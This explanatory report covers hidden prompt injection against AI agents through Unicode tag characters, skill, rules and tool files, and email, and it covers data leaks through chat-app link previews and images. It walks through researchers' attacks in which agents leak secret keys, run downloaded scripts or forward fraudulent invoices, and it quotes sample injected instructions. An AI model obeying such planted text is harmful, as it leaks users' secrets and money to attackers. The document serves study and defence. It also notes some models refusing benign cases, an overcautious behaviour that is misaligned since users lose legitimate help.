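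In *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, Nakibly and Babo (2026) took 43 hidden instructions from GitHub, all written by other people, and replayed them to five models. Each model played the agent that the attacker had targeted, such as one that sorts bug reports. The models could request four tools, including one for running commands, but the tools were dummies, so nothing could leak. To rule out coincidences, the researchers also ran each case without the hidden text, and counted an action as obedience only if the model didn't take it in that run.

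Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Terra never obeyed. The small, fast GPT-5.6 Luna obeyed eight of the 43 attacks, or 19%. In one of them, it contacted the attacker's server and printed settings from the machine it was supposedly running on. It obeyed four of the eight attempts to fake its verdict on a bug report, but only four of the 19 attempts to steal secrets. Companies tend to choose small models for work like this, where an agent has to read every new report.

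The larger Claude models often avoided the attack by giving no answer, Opus 5.5 in 22 of the 43 cases and Sonnet 5.5 in 16. Some of these refusals remained after the researchers removed the hidden text. Each model faced each attack only once, so a model that never obeyed in the test could still obey up to about 7% of the time.

These 43 attacks sat in HTML comments, which GitHub does not display but an agent reads as plain English, so the models had nothing to decode. Nakibly and Babo measured how often models obey readable text from a stranger, while Aiersilan and colleagues measured how often they obey encoded text from the user. Neither study shows how often a late-2026 agent would obey instructions written in tag characters in a stranger's email. A model that treats tool results as untrusted should resist these instructions as it resists the HTML comments, but one that has Python and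 tends to investigate odd characters will at least be able to read them.

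## Where hidden instructions enter, and who has used them

Attackers get hidden text to an agent mainly through source code, rules and skill files, tool descriptions, documents and web pages, and email. Different people write and review each of these, but most reviewers see only the text displayed on screen.

Researchers have demonstrated attacks by most of these routes. Evidence that criminals use them is much thinner.

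### Source code and bug reports

Anyone with a GitHub account can file an issue, which is a bug report or a request, or open a pull request, which proposes a change to a project's code. The project's maintainers are supposed to review both. Nakibly and Babo contrast these with the README, an introductory file that maintainers write and visitors' agents read. An attack in a README would harm the project's users, whereas one in an issue targets the maintainers' agents, which may be able to run commands or change the project.

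Maintainers can miss hidden text because the web page doesn't display it. In May 2025, GitHub (2025) added a warning to files that contain hidden Unicode characters and advised users to open them in an editor that shows the characters, such as VS Code. The warning helps with code but doesn't cover issues. Agents that sort new issues read each one as soon as it arrives, often before any maintainer does.

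In 2025, Rehberger tested four coding agents with instructions in tag characters:

| Agent | Where the hidden text was | What the agent did | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Jules | A GitHub issue | Added an extra function to a program, then compiled and ran it | Gemini |
| Amp | Harmless-looking text | Found a secret key and sent it out in a web address | Probably Claude or Gemini |
| Amazon Q Developer | A file | Ran commands | Claude |
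| Windsurf | A file that looked empty | Used its web tool | Claude Sonnet 3.7 |

The issue in Embrace The Red's *Google Jules is Vulnerable To Invisible Prompt Injection* contained a visible request for one harmless code comment and a hidden request for an extra function. When a user assigned an issue by tagging it, Jules copied the whole text, including the invisible characters. It then wrote a plan, which went ahead without the user's approval, and carried out both requests together. The interface didn't display the invisible characters, but the detailed plan listed the extra function in plain words, so a user who read it could have caught the attack.

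In Embrace The Red's *Amp Code*, hidden text contained an instruction for Amp, Sourcegraph's coding agent, to look up an environment variable, a setting that programs read from the computer and that often holds a password or key. Amp then leaked the value by putting it into the query string of a web address and requesting that address, either by reading a web page or by loading an image. Rehberger kept the search vague because models often refuse to put a key into an address when asked directly.

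The attack on Amp also worked better with a short visible command before the hidden text. Rehberger used a similar phrase against Amazon Q, telling it to decode and run what followed. A reviewer could notice such phrases. Even with the phrase, Claude sometimes refused, and invisible instructions were less reliable than ordinary text, according to Embrace The Red's *Amazon Q Developer for VS Code Vulnerable to Invisible Prompt Injection*. Rehberger also needed a separate flaw in Amazon Q to run arbitrary code.

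In Windsurf, whether hidden instructions worked depended on which model the user chose. Embrace The Red's *Sneaking Invisible Instructions by Developers in Windsurf* reports that Windsurf's own model, SWE-1, seemed to receive the invisible characters but didn't follow the instructions. Rehberger considers invisible text a less serious flaw than the agent using tools without asking the user, which visible instructions can exploit too. Hiding the instructions mainly makes the attack harder to notice.

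At the time, OpenAI was the only model maker Rehberger knew of that removed tag characters. Developers who built agents on other companies' models therefore had to remove them themselves, as the developers of Amp and Amazon Q later did.

### Rules files and skill files

A well-trained agent should distrust a stranger's bug report, but rules files and skill files contain instructions that the agent is meant to follow.

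A rules file tells a coding assistant which standards and style to use in a project. Developers write these files themselves or copy them from public collections. Karliner explains in *New Vulnerability in GitHub Copilot and Cursor* (2025) that teams tend to see them as harmless settings and rarely check them. Even a careful reviewer could have missed the hidden text, because GitHub's approval page for pull requests didn't display it.

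Karliner's team at Pillar Security, an AI security company, hid instructions in a rules file for the code editor Cursor, then asked Cursor's agent for a simple web page. The page included an extra script from a site the attacker controlled. The hidden instructions presented the script as a security requirement and included an order not to mention it, so the agent's reply didn't warn the developer. The team showed the same attack in GitHub Copilot. A poisoned rules file affects everyone who uses the agent on that project, and it often survives when other developers copy the project to start their own.

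Karliner gives no success rate for the attack, but the web page includes a live example. Its list of references contains an instruction, written in tag characters, for any AI that reads the page to print 20 evil emojis and add a joke about getting hacked.

Skill files give an agent a new ability, such as reviewing code for security flaws. Anthropic introduced them in October 2025, and other companies' agents now use them. At the start, the agent's software adds each skill's name and description to the system instructions, and it loads the rest when the agent needs it. An attacker who controls the description can therefore place text among the developer's instructions.

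Users are supposed to check the skills they install, usually with little help. *Agent Skill Supply Chain Risks*, on ramimac.me, warns that anyone can label a skill "official" or "verified" and that two skills can share a name. Anthropic advises people to use only skills from trusted sources.

A skill from a familiar source can still contain hidden instructions if someone has altered the copy. In February 2026, for Embrace The Red's *Scary Agent Skills*, Rehberger added one invisible passage to a real OpenAI skill about security practices. A user who read the file would have seen only OpenAI's advice. When Rehberger ran the skill, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, downloaded a script from his website and ran it. It didn't ask first because he had switched on automatic approval for commands.

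The attack also worked in GitHub Copilot with a Claude 4.5 model. But when Rehberger tried again on 10 February, Claude Code consistently detected the invisible characters and refused. He wasn't sure whether Anthropic had added a deliberate defence. The Claude website had no such protection for skills when he checked around the same time.

Rehberger also scanned OpenAI's skills and a public collection of skills for the agent OpenClaw. The invisible characters he found came mostly from emojis and a few test files for security scanners, and none spelled out a malicious instruction. Others had already found plenty of malware in public skills, so attackers were using this route, apparently without needing invisible text.

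### Tool descriptions

The developer of an MCP server writes its tool descriptions. The user reviews the server and typically approves it once, in a dialog box, but the model receives the descriptions at every step.

The Model Context Protocol does not require the dialog box to show exactly what the model will receive. Rashidi (2026), in *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol*, tested eight ways for a malicious server to pass instructions to a model. All eight put the instructions into the model's context, and four got past a simple filter that looked for suspicious phrases. Only the one that used Unicode tag characters both passed the filter and stayed invisible to the user.

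A server can also change a description after the user has approved it, and the protocol doesn't require the agent's software to ask again. Even a reviewer with a tool for revealing hidden characters would then have checked only the old text. Rashidi measured whether the instructions reached the context, not whether a model obeyed them. The tests used a sample client, and developers of a real agent could add stricter checks.

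### Documents and web pages

Anyone can publish a web page, and in many organisations outsiders can send or share documents. Often nobody checks this text before the agent reads it, because people use agents to avoid reading it themselves. A recruiter who asks a model to rank 300 résumés won't first inspect each one for hidden text.

Job applicants also have a reason to hide instructions in their résumés. Nakibly and Babo cite a study that found hidden injections in about 1% of real résumés. Another study found about 15,300 injections in 1.2 billion web addresses, or 13 per million. Many of those came from site owners who wanted to disrupt AI crawlers or protect their content. The web study searched for nearly 4,000 telltale phrases, so it could have missed instructions written in tag characters unless it decoded the characters first.

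Private documents in office software face the same risk. The OECD's *Google Gemini AI Vulnerable to ASCII Smuggling Attacks, No Fix Planned* (2025) summarises research in which invisible characters could steer Gemini, with particular risks in Google's office suite, Workspace.

### Email

Anyone who knows an email address can send it a message containing hidden instructions. A spam filter may judge the message mainly by its sender and links, and the recipient sees only what the mail program displays. An email agent, however, may receive the whole message, including the hidden text.

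Sublime Security's *Shut down prompt injection attacks targeting AI email agents and tools* describes two aims for injections in email. Some are meant to make an agent take actions such as forwarding or deleting messages. Others are meant to make an AI security filter classify a malicious email as safe. Sublime calls only the second kind "indirect" injection, though most researchers use the term more broadly.

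One email can target both a person and an agent. Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, describes a campaign that the security company Barracuda analysed. The sample email seemed to come from the recipient's own address and carried a password-protected attachment, which a filter can't easily open. If the recipient ignored the email, hidden text could make an AI assistant's summary describe it as legitimate or urgent. Barracuda lists zero-width characters among four common ways to hide such text. It did not say how widespread the campaign was.

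### The October 2026 invoice campaign

On 22 October 2026, Sublime Security saw invoice fraud that used tag characters to instruct email agents. It published its findings four days later in *Invoice fraud campaign adds prompt injection aimed at email AI agents*. *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) describes the case in detail.

The visible part of each email was a conventional fraud. The attackers sent invoices for about $88,000 that appeared to come from a North American cybersecurity company. They posed as a co-founder or chief executive of the target organisation and usually wrote to its financial controller. A fake chain of earlier replies made it look as if the purchase was already under discussion, and an expiring 10% discount pressured the recipient to pay quickly.

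The attackers hid the instruction in two ways. They put it in a part of the email's HTML with white text, a one-pixel font, and no height or width, and they wrote it in tag characters. If a program removed the formatting, the tag characters would probably still be invisible, and if it displayed them as empty boxes, the formatting would hide the boxes.

The decoded text was an instruction for the agent to forward the email, with its PDF invoice unchanged, to an address at the target's own organisation. The address began with "ap.confirm", followed by a plus sign and a variation on the controller's username. The "ap" presumably stood for accounts payable, the department that pays bills. Many email systems ignore the plus sign and anything between it and the @ sign, so the message would go to a mailbox called "ap.confirm", if the organisation had one. The attackers had apparently researched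 their targets but may have guessed the mailbox name.

If the agent obeyed, it would forward the fraudulent invoice from the financial controller's account to the people or software that pay bills. A clerk might reasonably take that as approval. No private data would leave the organisation, and even an agent that can't contact outsiders could do this harm if it can forward mail to colleagues.

Sublime tested the email on several models, which Trent does not name. Some never mentioned the hidden text, some included it in their summaries, and some recognised the injection and advised the user to report the email. The models that never mentioned the text are hard to interpret, because they may have ignored the instruction, failed to decode it or never received it. A model that repeats the instruction in a summary has decoded it, and a user could mistake the instruction for a genuine request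 in the email.

Trent does not say how many emails were sent, and mentions no agent that forwarded an invoice or organisation that lost money. The case proves that criminals have tried the method, but not that it has worked. They risked little by adding the hidden text, since the visible fraud could succeed without it. Microsoft (2026) describes a similar fraud in which attackers posed as chief executives, sent more than a million emails and asked for payments of nearly $50,000.

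### Microsoft's phishing detections

Kochavi and Wolstencroft (2026) report in *ASCII smuggling crosses over from AI prompt injection to phishing evasion* that earlier in 2026, Microsoft researchers searched email for tag characters to find hidden instructions to AI and got a huge number of matches. After they excluded flag emojis, most of the remaining matches were harmless. Many came from email security systems or from researchers testing the technique.

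The search matched about 21,000 messages on 8 February and more than 1.3 million the next day. Most of the new messages advertised business loans and credit lines, and they came from about 150 web domains with names built from words such as "capital", "funding" and "boost". In the first weeks, the daily total ranged from one million to 2.37 million on weekdays and fell almost to zero at weekends, which suggests that the senders used a scheduled bulk-mailing system. The numbers declined from March and dropped sharply after 15 May.

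When Microsoft examined a sample, it found that the senders had put single invisible characters inside financial words and had included no instructions to an AI. In one example, U+E0020, the tag character for a space, separates "fun" from "ding". A person still reads "funding", but a filter that searches for that exact word finds no match. An AI filter may also split the altered word into unfamiliar tokens and miss its usual association with spam.

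Spammers have long split words with zero-width spaces and similar characters. Microsoft suggests that the senders in this phishing campaign borrowed tag characters after research on ASCII smuggling made them famous. The characters probably did little to evade Microsoft's own filters, which flagged over 99% of the messages for other reasons, such as the reputation of the sender or link. The wider campaign began before the senders adopted tag characters and continued after they stopped using them.

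### How common the attacks are

Counts of tag characters rose sixtyfold between 8 and 9 February, but Microsoft's sample suggests that almost none of the rise involved instructions to an AI agent. Microsoft does not say how many messages it examined. Malware can also inflate such counts. *Obfuscated Files or Information*, an entry in MITRE ATT&CK's public catalogue of attackers' methods, describes how attackers use invisible characters to hide malicious code. To identify prompt injection, an investigator has to decode the characters and read the result.

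Sublime's case is a confirmed example but seems unusual. In June 2026, Scholten and Filar wrote in *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection* that almost all the injections Sublime had seen in real email tried to fool AI security tools. SC Media's *Malicious email with prompt injection targets AI-based scanners* describes one from September 2025, a fake Booking.com invoice with hidden HTML text instructing any language model to classify it as "benign". Other phishing emails contain hidden text but no instructions. Sublime found one padded with text from a harmless newsletter, which could make the whole message look safer to a filter.

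Few of these attempts have documented victims. A researcher told IT Brew that he had seen a few dozen cases of hidden text in one week but had not seen the method work. In May 2026, the security company Darktrace counted only a handful of confirmed victims of prompt injection (*Comment les attaques par injection de prompt transmises par email peuvent cibler*). The true number may be higher, because successful attacks can go unnoticed, particularly if an agent's summary leaves out what it did.

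Better figures are available for GitHub because its issues are public. Nakibly and Babo searched about 143 million issues, pull requests and comments, mostly from August 2025 to September 2026. They confirmed 43 attacks, or one in 3.3 million items, and replayed them to models. Far more of the hidden text addressed to AI was harmless. In two-thirds of the 2,281 cases they confirmed, a project was coordinating its own agents. An AI classifier labelled 1,019 items as attacks, but human reviewers confirmed only 32 of them and found another 11 that it had labelled as something else.

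The average rate understates the danger to prominent projects. Nineteen of the attacks targeted Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, GitHub or the software company Elastic. Nine named the agent's actual tools or output settings, so the attackers had studied how the project used its agent. Some attackers may have been security researchers, since six attacks sent data to services that researchers often use to prove a flaw exists. In November 2026, 34 of the 43 attacks were still online and unchanged, including some in issues that maintainers had closed.

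The study provides less evidence about invisible characters. Nakibly and Babo found them in 1,777 of two million README files, nearly all for legitimate reasons such as emojis or Persian spelling. Only one file used them to hide an instruction for visiting agents, which was to praise a contributor's work. But attackers rarely use READMEs, which outsiders can't edit freely. Thirty-nine of the 43 attacks appeared in issues, which the researchers searched only for HTML comments. They would have missed an issue with instructions in tag characters, like the one Rehberger used against Jules.

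## How a link preview sends data to an outside server

A hidden instruction does harm only if an agent acts on it, and one of the simplest actions an attacker can ask for is sending a chat message that contains a link. Many chat apps turn a link into a preview, a small card with the linked page's title, a summary and often an image. Slack and some other platforms call this unfurling. The title and image come from the linked page, so a machine has to request that page before the app can show the card.

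### From message to card

Suppose an agent posts a message in a private Slack channel, and the message links to the made-up address `collector.example/collect?note=dentist+on+tuesday`. The developer guide Slack's *Unfurling links in messages* and the company's notes on its web robots describe what happens next:

1. Slack searches the message for complete addresses, meaning those that start with "http" or "https".
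2. It checks whether the workspace has an app that handles links to that site. For an attacker's site it normally has none, so Slack's own robot takes over.
3. The robot, which runs on Slack's servers, connects to `collector.example` and requests the page, giving the full path and query string.
4. The outside server logs the request and returns the page, or an error message if no such page exists.
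5. The robot looks in the page's HTML for tags that state a title, summary and image for previews. If the tags name an image, it requests that too.
6. Slack shows the card under the message.

The data has left by the third step. An attacker doesn't need the card, and deleting the message afterwards doesn't remove the line from the outside server's log. Slack designed the robot to download as little of each page as it can, but the first request still sends the whole query string.

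A message may leak data even if no preview card appears. Slack's help page *Share links and set preview preferences* explains that a page without preview tags gets no card, but Slack's robot has to request the page to check for them. According to Slack's developer guide, the company has to request each posted address before it can tell what sort of content is there. An attacker whose server returns only errors would therefore receive the data without a card appearing in the channel.

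### What the outside server records

The request from this example would produce a log line much like this one:

```
203.0.113.7 - - [16/Nov/2026:09:12:31 +0000] "GET /collect?note=dentist+on+tuesday HTTP/1.1" 404 152 "-" "Slackbot-LinkExpanding 1.0"
```

| Part of the line | What it records |
|---|---|
| 203.0.113.7 | The network address of the machine that made the request, here a Slack server |
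| 16/Nov/2026:09:12:31 +0000 | The date and time |
| GET /collect?note=dentist+on+tuesday | The request, with its path and query string |
| 404 152 | The code for "page not found" and the size of the reply in bytes |
| "-" | The page that led to the request, blank here |
| Slackbot-LinkExpanding 1.0 | The name that the fetching program gives itself, called the user agent |

The log line doesn't identify the channel or the person using the agent, though the data in the query string may. The victim's organisation can't read this log because it is on the attacker's server.

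In April 2023, Johann Rehberger posted links to his own web server in several chat apps and published the resulting log lines in Embrace The Red's *Don't blindly trust LLM responses. Threats to chatbots*. They include these names:

| App | Fetching program's name in the log |
|---|---|
| Slack | Slackbot-LinkExpanding 1.0 |
| Discord | Discordbot/2.0 |
| Microsoft Teams | SkypeUriPreview Preview/0.5 |
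| Telegram | TelegramBot (like TwitterBot) |
| Signal | WhatsApp/2 |

The name sent with a request is useful but weak evidence of which program made it, because a program can send any name. Signal's requests, for example, used the name of a competitor, WhatsApp.

The log also shows that two of the apps requested addresses before Rehberger sent the message. Telegram made six requests in about two seconds, starting with `/te`, `/tele` and `/teleg` and ending with `/telegram`. Signal requested a new address after every letter. A person who types a private address into one of these apps and then decides not to send it may already have sent most of it to the outside server. An agent usually submits its message in one piece, so the server gets the complete address at once.

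### Which machine makes the request

Chat apps differ in which machine fetches the page, and this determines whether a company can notice the request. Mysk's *Link Previews* (2020) compared how popular phone apps fetch pages. For each method, the table adds what could be detected by a company firewall, which monitors traffic between the company's network and the internet.

| Who fetches the page | Would a company firewall see the request? | Apps with this design in 2020 |
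|---|---|---|
| The platform's servers | No, because it never crosses the company's network | Slack, Discord, Zoom, Facebook Messenger, Instagram, LinkedIn, Twitter |
| The sender's device | Yes, if the device is on the company's network | iMessage, WhatsApp, Viber, Signal with previews on |
| Each receiver's device | Yes, for receivers on the company's network | Two apps, which the researchers did not name |
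| Nobody | There is no request | Threema, TikTok, WeChat, Signal with previews off |

Even when the request passes through a company's firewall, the firewall can usually read only the name of the outside server, because encryption hides the path and query string unless the company decrypts its staff's traffic. With the platform design, a Slack server outside the company's network makes the request to the attacker, so the firewall can detect only an ordinary encrypted connection to Slack, which the company has approved.

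The researchers considered it worst for privacy when the receiver's app fetched the preview. Anyone could send a link to their own server and learn the receiver's network address, and therefore their rough location, even if the receiver never tapped the link. Reddit's chat was among the apps that worked this way, according to SecurityWeek. If the platform's servers fetch the preview instead, users' network addresses stay hidden, but the company behind the app may copy whatever the link leads to. Mysk found that Slack's servers would download up to 50 megabytes from a link and Discord's up to 15, enough for most private documents. Slack told the researchers that it kept previews for only about 30 minutes.

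End-to-end encryption should prevent a messaging platform from generating link previews on its own servers, because the platform cannot read the messages. But in the Japanese app LINE, the phone decrypted the message and sent the link to a LINE server. That server also forwarded both users' IP addresses to the linked site. After researchers complained, LINE stopped forwarding the addresses but kept using the server.

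WhatsApp's sender design relies on a phone running its app to build the preview, but an agent is often a program on a server. If that program posts a link without building a preview, the link may not trigger any request to the page. The same agent could therefore leak data through Slack but not through WhatsApp, even with an identical message.

### What four apps do by default

Slack unfurls links by default, whether a person or an app posts them. This includes links in messages sent through a webhook, an address that lets outside software post to a channel. However, one example in the guide shows a webhook message with a link to an ordinary text page and states that the link will not unfurl. Rehberger tried the same thing for Embrace The Red's *The dangers of AI agents unfurling hyperlinks* (2024), and his server's log showed a request from Slack's robot. The example may mean only that no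 preview card appears, which would not prevent a leak. A Slack member can hide previews in their personal preferences, but this seems to change only what that member sees.

Microsoft's guide *Manage messaging policies in Teams* lists a setting that lets administrators turn URL previews on or off, but it doesn't state the default. An example policy published by Petri, a site for IT professionals, has previews on even though it bans private chat. That is weak evidence that previews are on by default, but it fits Rehberger's log, and Australia's cyber security agency, ASD, specifically sets previews to "off" in its model configuration. In the free version of Teams, Microsoft requests the address while the user is still typing. If the page provides no data for a preview, Microsoft queries its search engine, Bing, so a second service may also receive the address.

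Telegram's programming interface for bots, which are accounts that software controls, lets developers disable the link preview for a message. By default, Telegram previews the first address in the text, according to python-telegram-bot's *LinkPreviewOptions*, the manual for a popular library for building such bots. Developers who never think about previews will therefore leave them on.

The evidence for Discord comes from outside tests. Mysk's researchers found in 2020 that Discord's servers fetched links, and Rehberger recorded a request from Discord's bot in 2023.

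All four apps can fetch an agent's link without anyone requesting it, and at least three fetch it from the platform's own servers. Positive Security's *MS Teams* (2021) confirmed this for Teams. Its researchers also found that Microsoft's preview service did not check where a link led, so an outsider could make it send requests to machines inside Microsoft's own network and learn a little about the replies. Microsoft declined to fix this in the version then in use. The service also copied preview images to a Microsoft site to protect users' network addresses, but a sender could alter the message so that Android phones loaded the image directly from elsewhere. When the researchers tested again nine months after their report, the Android flaw was the only one of four that Microsoft seemed to have fixed.

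### When nobody chose the link

People worried about automatic requests long before agents could post messages. In 2013, a reader of the German magazine Heise noticed that a machine belonging to Microsoft, which owned Skype, was requesting addresses that people had sent in Skype chats. Heise confirmed this using encrypted addresses that contained made-up login details, according to Virus Bulletin's *Microsoft 'found to make requests' to URLs shared via Skype* (2013). Skype pointed to the section on spam scanning in its privacy policy. Heise doubted this explanation because the machine requested only a page's headers, the technical information that precedes the content, and a spam scanner would need the content itself. Virus Bulletin sided with Skype, since malicious links often redirect to another address. Whatever the purpose of the requests, even a request for headers alone contains the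 full address and can leak any data in it.

In the Skype case, the concern was that Microsoft might learn something from a private chat. In 2020, the concerns were that the platform might copy a document or that a stranger might learn a user's location. The linked site's owner learned little from the address itself, because the site had usually created it, as a photo site does when it issues a link to a user's holiday photo.

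When an agent has been injected, the attacker picks the server, and the agent adds to the link text from its context that the server's owner has never seen. Mysk's researchers noted that generating previews in the sender's app assumes "whoever is sending the link must trust it". Previews generated by a platform's servers seem harmless under the same assumption, that a person found a page, considered it worth sharing and pasted its address. If an agent writes the message, its user may not know that it contains a link until the preview appears.

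Rehberger described the resulting leak in 2023, after building a chatbot for Discord. He showed that a model could summarise the conversation and append the summary to a link, and that Discord's preview bot would then send the summary to the server named in the link. He thought the danger was limited as long as nothing in the conversation came from an attacker. It became serious once the chatbot could search the web or read other outside material, as most agents now can.

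His 2024 article applied this to Slack apps, using the example of a chatbot that analyses a website containing a planted instruction. Willison (2024) said he had not thought of this route before. Slack now advises developers to consider disabling unfurling for messages that a language model writes. The 2025 leak through Anthropic's Slack MCP server also used unfurling.

A person reading the reply may not notice the data in the link. Slack lets an app show a label in place of an address, so the link can appear as a few ordinary words. Embrace The Red adds that an attacker could write the stolen data in tag characters, a technique first used to get instructions into an agent. The data would then be invisible even in a link that shows its full address.

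Without a preview, the attack works only if the user clicks the link, and some users will ignore it or find it odd. A preview leaks the data without any action from the user at that moment, so researchers call the attack "zero-click." The user may have asked the agent an ordinary question just before.

### PromptArmor's public test

In February 2026, the security company PromptArmor set up a website to find out which combinations of agent and chat app were exposed, and invited people to test their own agents on it. *Data Exfil from Agents in Messaging Apps* describes the site. If an agent posted a link to the site and the chat app fetched it, the site logged the request and displayed the data in the query string. One log that PromptArmor published contained a name and an API key, which is a password that one program uses to access another.

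The log line showed which program fetched the link but not which agent had written it. So PromptArmor let participants "claim" their entries and add the agent's name, and used these claims to rank the riskiest pairings. Participants could also report that an agent had posted a link without triggering a preview, and PromptArmor charted those pairings separately.

PromptArmor focuses mostly on OpenClaw on Telegram, which leaked data with its default settings. Trend Micro describes OpenClaw as an agent that people run on their own machines and instruct through apps such as WhatsApp, Telegram or Slack. It can handle files, run commands and organise an inbox, so its context may contain almost anything its owner keeps on a computer. When PromptArmor turned off Telegram's previews in OpenClaw's configuration, the data stopped arriving.

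Apostol's *AI Agents Leak Data via Messaging App Link Previews* reports that other pairings also leaked data, including Teams with Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents, and Slack with certain bots. It also lists Discord among the affected platforms. Large organisations use these products, so the problem extends well beyond hobbyists running experimental agents at home.

A logged request is good evidence that a pairing could leak, at least with the participant's settings. The rankings are much less informative. People chose whether to take part, so a pairing could rank high because many were curious about it, and OpenClaw was the most talked-about agent at the time. PromptArmor also relied on participants to name the right agent.

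Reports that a pairing is safe are even weaker evidence, because a request may be missing for other reasons. The participant might have turned off previews and forgotten, or the model might have refused to write the link. Slack's bot also stores the response from each address for about half an hour across the whole service, so if two people tested the same address within that time, the second might have seen no request and wrongly concluded that the pairing was safe.

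The test also covered only the last part of an attack, in which the app fetches a link the agent has already written. A full attack also needs an injection that gets the agent to write the link, and a well-trained model might resist nearly all such injections even in an app that fetches every link. A model that follows injections easily could also be running in an app that has no previews, so the links it writes wouldn't be fetched automatically.

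### Images that load by themselves

Many chat windows and email programs display an image by loading it from an address in the message, so an injected agent can leak private data by putting it in that address, as it can with a link. Amp leaked a key this way in one of Rehberger's 2025 tests, and Microsoft 365 Copilot leaked data the same way in the EchoLeak attack that year.

The main difference between an image and a link preview is usually where the request comes from. An image normally loads on the user's own device when the message appears on screen, so a company firewall may detect the request, and the data isn't sent until someone opens the message. When the platform's servers generate a link preview, they send the request as soon as the agent posts the message, even if nobody opens it.

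In the image version, the user only has to open a message, as a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot Cowork shows. The agent could email its user without asking for approval. Although the emails went only to the user, they could include images from outside servers, and opening an email was enough to send the user's data to those servers (Willison, 2026). OneDrive, Microsoft's file storage service, can create download links that work without a login, so an attacker who obtained such a link from an image request could download the file itself.

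Slack fetches images that people post in its channels through its own server, which protects users' network addresses but also means the request doesn't pass through the company firewall. If an agent can post to Slack, data can therefore still leak through images there, even when the developer blocks outside images in the agent's own chat window.

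## Three leaks followed from start to finish

Researchers have documented three leaks, all tests rather than criminal attacks, in enough detail to trace each one from the planted instruction to the outside server. Rehberger demonstrated two, and the third comes from Aim Labs, the research group of the security company Aim Security.

| | Slack MCP server (2025) | Microsoft 365 Copilot (2024) | EchoLeak (2025) |
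|---|---|---|---|
| How did the instruction get in? | Invisible text in a source file | An email or shared document | An email |
| What could the agent reach? | A file of secret keys, Slack messages | The user's email and documents | Email, documents and Teams chats |
| How did the data leave? | Slack fetched a link to preview it | In invisible characters inside a link | In an image address, through a Teams server |
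| Did the leak need a click? | No | Yes | No |
| Which change would have broken the chain? | Turning off previews for the agent's posts | Not showing links to outside sites | Removing every form of outside link and image from answers |

### A secret key in a private Slack channel

When Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol, it published several sample servers, including one that connected agents to Slack. Anthropic had stopped maintaining the Slack server by the time Rehberger published his advisory in 2025, but the server still had more than 14,000 downloads a week. Embrace The Red estimates that tens of thousands of installations could be vulnerable. The estimate is rough because one company's automated systems may download the same package many times. An installation is at risk only if its agent reads text from outsiders and has access to private information.

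In the main demonstration, the leak happened in five steps:

1. A developer asked Claude Code to analyse a source file. The file contained an instruction in tag characters.
2. Claude Code followed the instruction and opened the project's .env file. Developers commonly use this plain text file to store passwords and keys, so that they don't have to write them into the code itself.
3. Claude Code put a key from the file into a web address and asked the MCP server to post the address to Slack.
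4. The MCP server passed the message on without telling Slack not to unfurl the link.
5. Slack's preview programs requested the address, which delivered the key to the attacker's server.

The attacker can receive the key several times. If the link leads to an image, three Slack programs request it: Slack-LinkExpanding, Slackbot 1.0 and Slack-ImgProxy. *Anthropic Slack MCP Server Data Exfiltration via Link Unfurling*, an advisory from VulnCheck, a company that tracks software flaws, lists the same three. Each request contains the whole address, so the attacker needs only one. After such a leak, the developer has to cancel the key and create a new one. A copy of the Slack message is worth keeping because its link shows what leaked and which server received it.

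### Why one private channel looked safe

Most agents ask the user for permission before they use a tool, but many users turn off these requests as they get used to the agent. Rehberger calls this the "normalization of deviance", in which people accept a risky shortcut because nothing has gone wrong so far.

Posting to Slack seems safe to approve automatically, especially since the user can restrict this MCP server to a single private channel. The worst outcome seems to be a strange or embarrassing message that only a few colleagues see.

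A Slack channel's membership list controls who can read a message, but not which servers Slack contacts when it prepares a link preview. An agent that can post a link in the channel can therefore make Slack send a request to any public web server, with any text in the address. This lets the agent send data to the internet through Slack, even if its developer gave it no tool for opening web pages.

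VulnCheck calls the leak "zero-click", which is accurate if the agent can post without asking for approval. If the user has kept approval requests on, someone has to approve the message first and might notice the key in the link.

A second demonstration shows why approval might not help much. The user asked Claude Desktop, Anthropic's desktop chat program, to summarise a document and post the summary for the team. The document contained an instruction, in readable text, to find the latest message in a different Slack channel, add it to a link and post the link in the team's private channel. Rehberger's server received the message, "The code is Trust No AI!", in the query string.

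This user was expecting a Slack post and might well have approved it without examining the link. The Slack server also supplied both the private data and the means of sending it out, so the attacker needed only the instruction to come from somewhere else.

Removing tag characters from the source file would have stopped the Claude Code demonstration, but not the one with readable text. Turning off unfurling for links and images would have stopped both. When Rehberger changed the MCP server to do this, Slack no longer unfurled the link. The agent could still have posted the key for everyone in the channel to read, but the key would have stayed inside Slack unless someone clicked the link.

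Rehberger retested his altered skill file in February 2026 and found that Claude Code had become more resistant to instructions in invisible text. But that doesn't fix the MCP server, which also works with other agents, such as those in Windsurf and VS Code. He is particularly concerned about companies that use the server in automated systems for testing and releasing their software. These systems may run with nobody watching, and an attacker who knows what triggers the agent also knows where to plant an instruction.

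### Stolen email inside an ordinary-looking link

Invisible characters carried an instruction to the agent in the Slack demonstration, but an earlier attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot used them to carry stolen data out. Copilot is an assistant that can search a user's email and documents, and Embrace The Red's *Microsoft Copilot* describes how Rehberger made it leak them. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Exposes User Data Risks* dates the post to 26 August 2024.

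The instruction arrived in an email or a shared document. Some sharing settings let an attacker send a document without the victim having to accept it. The attack began when the victim asked Copilot about the email or document, for example by requesting its key points.

The planted text contained an instruction to search for another email with a particular title. Copilot ran the search without the user's approval. A stranger could therefore choose which of the user's private emails entered the context, without waiting for the user to ask about something valuable. Rehberger used this to obtain sales figures and Slack login confirmation codes.

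Copilot then had to copy the email into a link without making the link look suspicious. The planted text included an instruction to write the stolen words in tag characters at the end of a web address. Rehberger also included a short greeting, already encoded, because models do this more reliably with an example to copy. The instruction itself could be in readable text, although an attacker could have hidden that too.

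The user saw a normal link and a suggestion to click it for details. Clicking it sent the entire address, including the invisible part, to Rehberger's server.

A browser cannot send tag characters in an address as they are. It writes each of their bytes as a percent sign followed by two hexadecimal digits, which makes the hidden text easy to recognise in a log. Suppose an investigator finds this made-up path:

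`/report/%F3%A0%81%AB%F3%A0%80%B7`

The investigator can decode it as follows:

| Bytes in the log | How to recover the character | Result |
|---|---|---|
| F3 A0 81 AB | The third byte is 81, so subtract 40 from the last byte: AB − 40 = 6B | k |
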